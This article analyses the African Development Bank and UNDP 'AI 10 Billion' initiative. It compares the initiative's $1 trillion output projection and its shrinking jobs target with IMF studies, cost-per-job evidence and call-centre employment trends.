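Schindler and colleagues estimate that, under current conditions, AI will raise the region's productivity by 0.2% over ten years and its GDP by 0.4%. Three of them give 0.2% as the GDP figure in *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026). Schindler called the gain "a rounding error" in *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (Reuters, 2026).

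The estimate is low partly because about 77% of jobs in the region involve mostly physical or other work that AI barely affects, compared with about 45% in Europe. AI adoption in the region is also below 10%.

The economists then calculate what would happen if governments removed the main obstacles.

| Change | Added to the ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 points |
| AI affects more sectors | 0.3 points |
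| Faster adoption | 0.8 points |
| Larger gains in farming | 0.8 points |
| **Productivity gain** | **2.1%** |
| Extra investment that follows | 1.9 points |
| **GDP gain** | **4.0%** |

The IMF economists' optimistic case is a 4% gain, which would be worth about $170 billion in 2035 on the Bank's current path. The Bank's pessimistic case, a drift scenario in which little changes, is higher, at $250 billion, or 5.9%.

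### Why the estimates differ so much

Most other economists' estimates are closer to the IMF study than to the Bank's report. Schindler and colleagues compare their results with several of these estimates. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose method they adapted, studied the United States, as did the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Aghion and Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation with more optimistic assumptions. AlHassan and colleagues covered the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia.

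| Estimate | Place | Gain over about ten years | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlHassan and colleagues (2026) | Low-income countries in the regions they studied | 0.1% to about 0.3% | Productivity |
| Acemoglu (2024) | United States | 0.7% | Productivity |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | United States | 1.5% | GDP |
| Cerutti and colleagues (2025) | World | 0.8% to 2.4% | Productivity |
| Schindler and colleagues | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.4% to 4.0% | GDP |
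| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | United States | Up to 6% | Productivity |
| Cyprus Mail, on PwC's scenarios | World | 1% to 15% | GDP |
| African Development Bank | Africa | 5.9% to 23.6% | GDP |

The World Bank does not appear to have published a comparable figure for Africa. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used a model to study the effects of a boost of 1.5 percentage points a year in 56 advanced and emerging economies. That comes to 16% over a decade, and with extra investment it could support a projection as large as the AfDB's, but the boost was an assumption fed into the model.

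The Bank wants AI use among small firms and public services to rise by 30 percentage points by 2032, which would take it to about 40%. The IMF study's faster adoption path reaches a similar level, so adoption doesn't explain the gap between the two projections.

The difference must lie mostly in exposure and savings. With the IMF study's allowance for extra investment, a 24% rise in GDP requires productivity to rise by about 12%. If 40% of the economy uses AI and it cuts the cost of each task by 30%, AI would have to help with every task in Africa to reach that figure, including manual work such as weeding fields and carrying bricks. This calculation treats the economy as one sector. Counting sales between firms would lower the share of tasks required, perhaps by almost half, but the share would still be far above the 22% or so of jobs that the IMF economists consider highly exposed.

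The capabilities of AI models affect both numbers. Acemoglu's method assumes savings of about 30%, based on early studies of AI at work. Schindler and colleagues point out that some newer studies find gains of almost 60% for programmers. Savings of 60% on every task would halve the exposure needed to reach the Bank's projection. But few Africans are programmers, and better models won't necessarily double the time that farmers save.

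The IMF study's upper estimate has weaknesses too. Its allowance for farming relies partly on results such as a 16.6% rise in yields from an AI text-message service. That result was measured over one season against a matched group of farmers. Matching is less reliable than random assignment, because farmers who sign up for a service may be more ambitious than similar-looking farmers who don't. A related IMF analysis finds that knock-on effects, such as workers and capital moving between sectors, may reduce annual growth by about 0.1 percentage point. Over ten years, that would cancel about a quarter of the 4% gain.

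### Could $10 billion produce $1 trillion?

The projected gain is 100 times the sum the initiative aims to raise. The actual gap is even larger, because the $10 billion is spread over a decade, while the $1 trillion is extra output in 2035 alone and would presumably continue in later years.

A very good development project might add 20 cents a year to output for each dollar invested. At that rate, $10 billion would add $2 billion a year, or 0.2% of the projected gain. Economies typically have $2 to $3 of buildings, machines and infrastructure for each dollar of annual output, so an extra $1 trillion of output would eventually need $2 trillion to $3 trillion of extra capital. AI 10 Billion would supply at most 0.5% of that.

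Most of the money would have to come from other investors, and some have already made commitments. Schindler and colleagues list about $4.1 billion, including $2 billion from the Chinese company Tencent for cloud computing, more than $300 million from Huawei, and $1 billion for the Kenyan data centre that ran into trouble over guarantees. In its report, the Bank also expects private investment in AI to reach 1% of GDP in its Scale Accelerator countries. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, that would be $1 billion a year, as much as the initiative plans to raise each year for all twenty countries.

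People also adopt AI without help from any programme. If a Nairobi accountant pays for a chatbot and finishes her work faster, her extra output counts towards the $1 trillion, even though the AfDB and UNDP did not contribute to it.

The partners commit to very little by promising to "contribute to" a $1 trillion gain. A programme contributes to a gain if the gain would have been even slightly smaller without it, so one successful farm advice line would be enough. The promise also sets no minimum size for the gain, so the initiative could still have contributed if AI added only $50 billion to Africa's output.

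National growth figures won't settle the question either. Suppose a country with an output of $50 billion receives $50 million a year from 2027 to 2035, and the money earns the 20% return above. By the end, annual output would be $90 million higher, or about 0.2%, which adds 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. The IMF's figures for regional growth in 2025 and 2026 differ by ten times that amount. The partners could get a much clearer answer by measuring each project's effect on its users against a comparison group.

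The initiative could be worthwhile even if it added far less than $1 trillion. In the IMF study, faster adoption adds 0.8 points to productivity. If the partners produced a tenth of that gain, by fixing a bad regulation or making a good service available in more languages, Africa's annual output in 2035 would be about $6 billion higher, which would be an excellent return on $10 billion.

### Reasons to expect less than $1 trillion

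Africa's recent history is the best reason to doubt the projection. Labour productivity in sub-Saharan Africa was about the same in 2024 as in 1991, according to Business Front's account of the IMF's regional outlook. Total factor productivity added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over the past 25 years. Even if extra investment supplied nearly half of the gain the Bank projects, AI alone would have to add more than four times that much to annual growth.

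Mobile phones, mobile money and the internet spread during those 25 years. Africans adopted mobile phones and mobile money quickly and benefited from them, yet the region's overall productivity barely rose. AI would have to raise productivity much more than these technologies did, in about ten years and in countries where many of the same obstacles remain. The World Bank's *Africa Economic Update April 2026* (2026) similarly describes Africa's growth problem as structural, citing low investment, weak productivity and limited job creation.

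Some obstacles are also slow to remove. Sub-Saharan Africa connects about 35 million people a year to electricity, but because of population growth, the number without power falls by only about 5 million. Even if AI tools were free, some countries might not be able to use them well. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) finds that the gains depend on a country's ability to absorb new technology, and that countries below a certain level of human capital (roughly, education and skills) are at a disadvantage. It recommends making AI easier to learn and use, as well as easier to access.

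### Reasons to expect more

One argument for a larger gain is that the IMF economists' exposure scores rest on research from 2021 to 2023, and AI has become far more capable since then. Work that looked safe from AI in 2023 may not be in 2030, especially if robots become cheap enough for physical jobs. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, which draws on a December 2025 workshop, takes seriously the possibility that automation will restructure the world economy.

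If that happens, the $25 trillion estimate of the global gain could be too low. If the gain were $50 trillion, Africa would need only 2% of it to get its $1 trillion, and the world economy would be about 30% larger in 2035 than without AI.

Standard estimates also leave out some of the most valuable effects. AI might speed up research into better seeds or a more effective malaria vaccine, and African countries could benefit from these without building data centres. AI could also make up for shortages of teachers. Schindler and colleagues cite a six-week chatbot tutoring programme in Nigerian secondary schools that produced learning gains equal to roughly two years of schooling. Few of those students will have worked for long by 2035, so most of the economic benefit would come later.

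Faster AI progress might not help Africa proportionally. A London bank can start using a better model within a day, while a Malawian farmer may still need a phone, a signal and money for fertiliser. Rich countries would probably gain first, and Africa's share of a larger total could shrink. Companies abroad might also use AI for work they now send to African call centres.

The $1 trillion projection is probably several times too high for 2035, mainly because it requires both a very large global gain from AI and an unusually large African share of it. It is more plausible for the 2040s, if AI keeps improving and electricity, phones and skills become more widespread in Africa.

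## The jobs target and how it has changed

The Bank and UNDP promise new jobs, though the number they promise has fallen sharply since the launch. This promise is separate from the projected 24% increase in Africa's output, which AI could bring about without new jobs if existing workers produced 24% more.

### From 45 million jobs to 25 million

The first jobs figure comes from the Bank's 2025 report. The table lists it with the four later figures and shows the initiative's $10 billion divided by each.

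| Date | Source | Jobs | Wording | Dollars per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | African Development Bank | 35–40 million | "net new digital and digitally enabled jobs" | Not tied to the $10 billion |
| February 2026 | Embassy of Italy in Kenya | Up to 45 million | "generate" | $222 |
| February 2026 | AfDB | Up to 40 million | "unlock" new jobs | $250 |
| 12 October 2026 | UNDP | 25 million | "can contribute to" | $400 |
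| 14 October 2026 | allAfrica | 25 million | "pourrait contribuer à la création" (could contribute to the creation) | $400 |

The 2025 figure was a forecast for the whole continent in "2035 and beyond", assuming that all five enablers improved together and that governments and companies everywhere spent heavily on AI. In February the partners made almost the same number the target for a single $10 billion programme, with a deadline of 2035. This is probably why the cost per job looks so low. The embassy's extra five million jobs have no obvious source.

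Neither October release explains the cut or mentions the earlier figures. The $10 billion and the $1 trillion projection stayed the same. The partners may have lowered the jobs number because they now put more weight on making existing workers more productive, which creates fewer new jobs than building an AI industry. Or they may have scaled it down to twenty countries, which would need to contain 63% of Africa's population and easily could. Both explanations are guesses. The lower number is more believable, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how the partners arrived at it.

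### What counts as a job

Suppose a call centre in Kigali hires 100 people (direct jobs). Its cleaning, catering and internet suppliers hire another 30 (indirect jobs), and the shops and minibus operators where these people spend their wages hire 40 (induced jobs). The gross total is 170 jobs. But if 30 of the call centre's new staff left jobs that nobody refilled, and a rival centre lost a contract and dismissed 50 people, the net gain is 90.

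Development banks also report jobs they have "supported". A bank that lends to a shop with five employees can count all five jobs, even if none was at risk. Better advice improves a farmer's job, which may be worth more to her than a new job would be to someone else, but it doesn't increase employment. A programme that adds up each year's employment can count one permanent job nine times between 2027 and 2035.

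Only the 2025 figure is explicitly net. In February the AfDB wrote of "new" jobs, which excludes existing jobs but leaves open whether other workers would be displaced. UNDP's wording in October is the loosest, because "contribute to 25 million jobs" could include jobs that the initiative supports or improves but does not create. The Bank's French text is narrower because it refers to creating jobs. None of the four 2026 texts specifies whether indirect and induced jobs count.

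"Digitally enabled" is also a broad category. It could include a motorcycle courier who now gets orders through an app, even if he was already a courier and has the same number of customers.

### The Bank's earlier target of 25 million

For 2016 to 2025, the Bank's earlier Jobs for Youth in Africa strategy, reproduced by allAfrica, also aimed to create 25 million jobs, and to benefit 50 million young people. The partners may have reused the jobs number, or the match may be a coincidence.

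In October 2025 the African Development Bank said that the strategy had mobilised more than $105 billion and projected that it would generate 19 million jobs by the end of the year, 76% of the target. The strategy applied to the whole Bank, and $105 billion is close to everything the Bank approves in a decade, so much of the total is probably ordinary lending for roads, power and farms that would have gone ahead anyway.

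The Bank's independent evaluation unit, IDEV, reviewed the strategy in 2023, when the strategy had about two years left. Désiré Guedon, chair of the board committee that oversees evaluations, wrote in IDEV's *Annual Report* that the review gave "important insights on its implementation" and recommended improvements for the remaining period.

An impact evaluation, which uses a comparison group, would be more useful for judging the 19 million figure. IDEV's *Work Program 2025* (2024) lists one, but it covers a single Jobs for Youth project and was still under way in December 2024, a year before the strategy ended. The total seems to rest mainly on the Bank's own estimates.

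The Bank has since tried to track employment more consistently. In July 2025, the Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO) launched a "marker system" that builds youth employment and skills into the Bank's investments across sectors (African Development Bank, *World Youth Skills Day*, 2025). The October releases do not say whether AI 10 Billion projects will use the system.

### What a job usually costs

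AI 10 Billion would cost $400 a job, far less than the roughly $5,500 a job under the Bank's earlier strategy. It would also cost less per job than expanding a call centre. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the French outsourcing company TP pledged R145 million to its South African operations this year to support 2,600 jobs. Another company, Atain, put R70 million into a Cape Town centre where it plans to add about 600 people.

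Researchers have measured the cost per job more carefully in a few programmes. YouWiN!, a business-plan competition run by the Nigerian government, gave 1,200 entrepreneurs about $50,000 each and chose some of the winners at random. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), David McKenzie of the World Bank compared winners with losers after three years and estimated that each extra job cost about $8,500. In a separate 2017 review, he found that vocational training in developing countries typically cost $17,000 to $60,000 for each additional person in work, because most trainees who found jobs would have found them anyway.

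| Programme or investment | Cost per job | Jobs from $10 billion at that cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion | $400 | 25 million | Target |
| TP, South Africa | $3,100 | 3.2 million | Company pledge |
| Jobs for Youth in Africa | $5,500 | 1.8 million | The Bank's projection |
| Atain, Cape Town | $6,500 | 1.5 million | Planned hiring |
| YouWiN!, Nigeria | $8,500 | 1.2 million | Randomised trial |
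| Vocational training | $17,000–60,000 | 170,000–590,000 | Review of trials |

The measured costs per job are higher than the promised ones partly because researchers subtract the jobs that would have existed without the programme. The comparison is rough, since the company figures leave out wages and the Nigerian figure leaves out suppliers' jobs. But even the cheapest investment in the table costs nearly eight times as much per job as AI 10 Billion's target implies.

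Reliable jobs figures are scarce because few programmes check their results. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Support to Jobs and Labor Market Reform* found that two-thirds of jobs indicators were on track in projects past their midpoint. It also concluded that little was known about whether the projects worked, because they measured results poorly or national labour statistics were weak.

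### How $400 a job could be enough

It is hard to believe that others will pay most of the cost of creating the jobs, especially as the $10 billion is already supposed to include private money. At the $5,500 per job implied by the Bank's earlier strategy, 25 million jobs would cost about $138 billion, so AI 10 Billion would have to attract almost $13 more for each dollar it raises.

Credit offers a better route, because a lender can use the same money repeatedly. The AI-scored loans to small Ethiopian firms averaged about $395. If a lender recovered $400 every six months and lent it out again, it could make 18 loans in nine years. To meet the target, only one borrower in 18 would then need to make a permanent hire she wouldn't otherwise have made. The randomised trial of digital loans in Nigeria found no significant effect on borrowers' incomes, so there is little reason to expect many borrowers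 to hire, though one in 18 is possible.

Data centres, by contrast, raise the average cost per job. A $100 million centre might employ 100 people after construction, at $1 million a job. If a tenth of the initiative's money went into such centres, the rest would have to produce a job for every $360. This kind of spending appeals to governments. Kenya's five-year AI strategy has a $1 billion budget, much of it for connectivity, data centres and innovation hubs, according to CSIS's *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*.

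The best argument for a low cost per job is that infrastructure can create many more jobs among the people who use it than among the people who run it. The World Bank's *Digital Africa* (2023) presents evidence that internet availability increased employment in African countries. Hjort and Poulsen (2019) studied the arrival of fast undersea cables and found that employment in connected areas rose by roughly 3% to 13% relative to unconnected areas, depending on the data. Less-educated workers benefited too. Their sample included twelve African countries, and a cable that serves several of them can cost a few hundred million dollars. It is unknown whether AI services will have a similar effect. The internet connected African businesses to customers and suppliers, while AI can also do some of the work itself.

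Finally, the partners may be defining an improved job generously. The hypothetical farm advice line described earlier would cost $12 million to build and would serve 500,000 farmers, or $24 per farmer. If the partners counted each farmer as an improved job, they could reach 25 million for $600 million, plus $75 million a year in running costs. The target is easy to meet under this definition but close to impossible if it means net new jobs, so the choice of definition matters more than whether the partners raise $8 billion or $10 billion.

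### When higher productivity creates jobs

The number of workers a business needs equals its output divided by output per worker. If AI raises output per worker, employment grows only when output grows by a larger percentage.

Suppose 100 call-centre agents handle 10,000 calls a day, and AI lets each agent handle 125 calls instead of 100. The cost per call falls by 20% if wages stay the same. If the lower price brings in 10% more calls, the centre needs only 88 agents, but if it brings in 50% more, the centre needs 120. The centre still needs 100 agents if calls rise by 25%, the same as the rise in productivity. More generally, if a company passes all its savings on to customers, it will hire when a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%.

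The effect on jobs depends heavily on what the business sells. People don't eat much more maize when it gets cheaper, so higher yields across a whole country tend to reduce the number of farmers it needs. But most African farmers work for themselves, so nobody will dismiss them, and their higher incomes could create jobs in nearby shops and workshops. An exporting factory has more room to grow because it can take sales from competitors abroad.

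Traders have less room to add jobs. If a loan lets a woman open a tomato stall and she takes half her customers from the stall next door, the programme can count a new business even though total sales barely change. The health ministry's budget determines how many staff public clinics employ, so AI is more likely to improve care there than to change employment.

Higher productivity would probably account for most of the added output, based on the Bank's own figures. Africa will probably have more than 600 million workers by 2035, so 25 million extra jobs would raise employment by about 4%. For output to rise by 24%, the average worker would also have to produce about 19% more.

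### Fewer call-centre jobs worldwide, more in South Africa

Call centres are an early place to look for displacement, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest quarter, after rising or holding steady in all 62 earlier readings since 2009.

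The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. But in middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call centres have stalled or shrunk, which a general economic slowdown wouldn't explain.

The people who leave usually don't move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, mostly for lower pay.

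South Africa's outsourcing industry, by contrast, added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, the most since 2018, and young people took about nine in ten of them, Mzekandaba reports. These jobs matter because the country's unemployment rate is 33.7%.

TP's plans help to explain how the two trends can coexist. The company wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, yet it is investing in South Africa. Companies may need fewer human agents overall while moving more of the remaining work to cheaper countries. African centres could then grow for several years while the industry shrinks, but only until there is no work left to move or AI becomes cheaper than African staff. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

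The Philippines is further along this path. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), but entry-level openings are a concern. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes export revenue that keeps rising while job growth slows, as expected from the arithmetic above when productivity starts to catch up with demand.

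Some economists expect AI to help offshore workers. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia thinks AI could similarly make hiring across borders easier by reducing language barriers. A Senegalese agent who speaks French and Wolof might then serve customers in Germany. The same tools would let agents elsewhere compete for French customers.

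Most African workers are less exposed to AI than call-centre staff, so the jobs at risk are a small share of employment. But many are entry-level office posts that have given women and young people a way into steady work, according to an ILO paper cited by Revelio Labs. Losing 10,000 of these posts would hurt these groups even if AI created as many jobs for experienced engineers. Investors on a panel summarised in the Wheeler Institute's *AI for Africa* discussed centres where people and AI handle customers together, which could preserve some of these openings.

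Outsourcing alone can't supply the 25 million jobs the partners promise. Reaching that total over the nine years from 2027 to 2035 would take about 2.8 million new jobs a year, 105 times what South Africa's outsourcing industry added in its best year since 2018.

### One job for every twelve young people

UNDP expects more than 300 million young Africans to reach working age within ten years. Twenty-five million jobs would employ about one in twelve of them, if every job went to a young person.

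Not all of the 300 million will look for work immediately, since many will study or care for their families. The World Bank estimates that more than 22 million Africans join the workforce each year, which would make the ratio about one in nine over a decade. Nguimkeu (2026), in *Foresight Africa 2026*, gives a lower figure of 12 million a year and compares it with only 3 million new formal wage jobs. Both of those numbers come from the African Development Bank's 2016 strategy, so they are probably out of date.

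Even so, the target is ambitious. If the initiative's 2.8 million jobs a year were all formal and additional, they would almost double the number of formal jobs Africa creates each year. If most were informal, such as running a phone-repair stall or working a few delivery shifts a week, the partners could reach the target more easily, but the workers' pay would be lower and less regular.

About 275 million of the young people would still have to find work elsewhere, mostly on family farms, in markets and in small workshops. For them, a service that makes existing work pay better could matter more than the jobs target.
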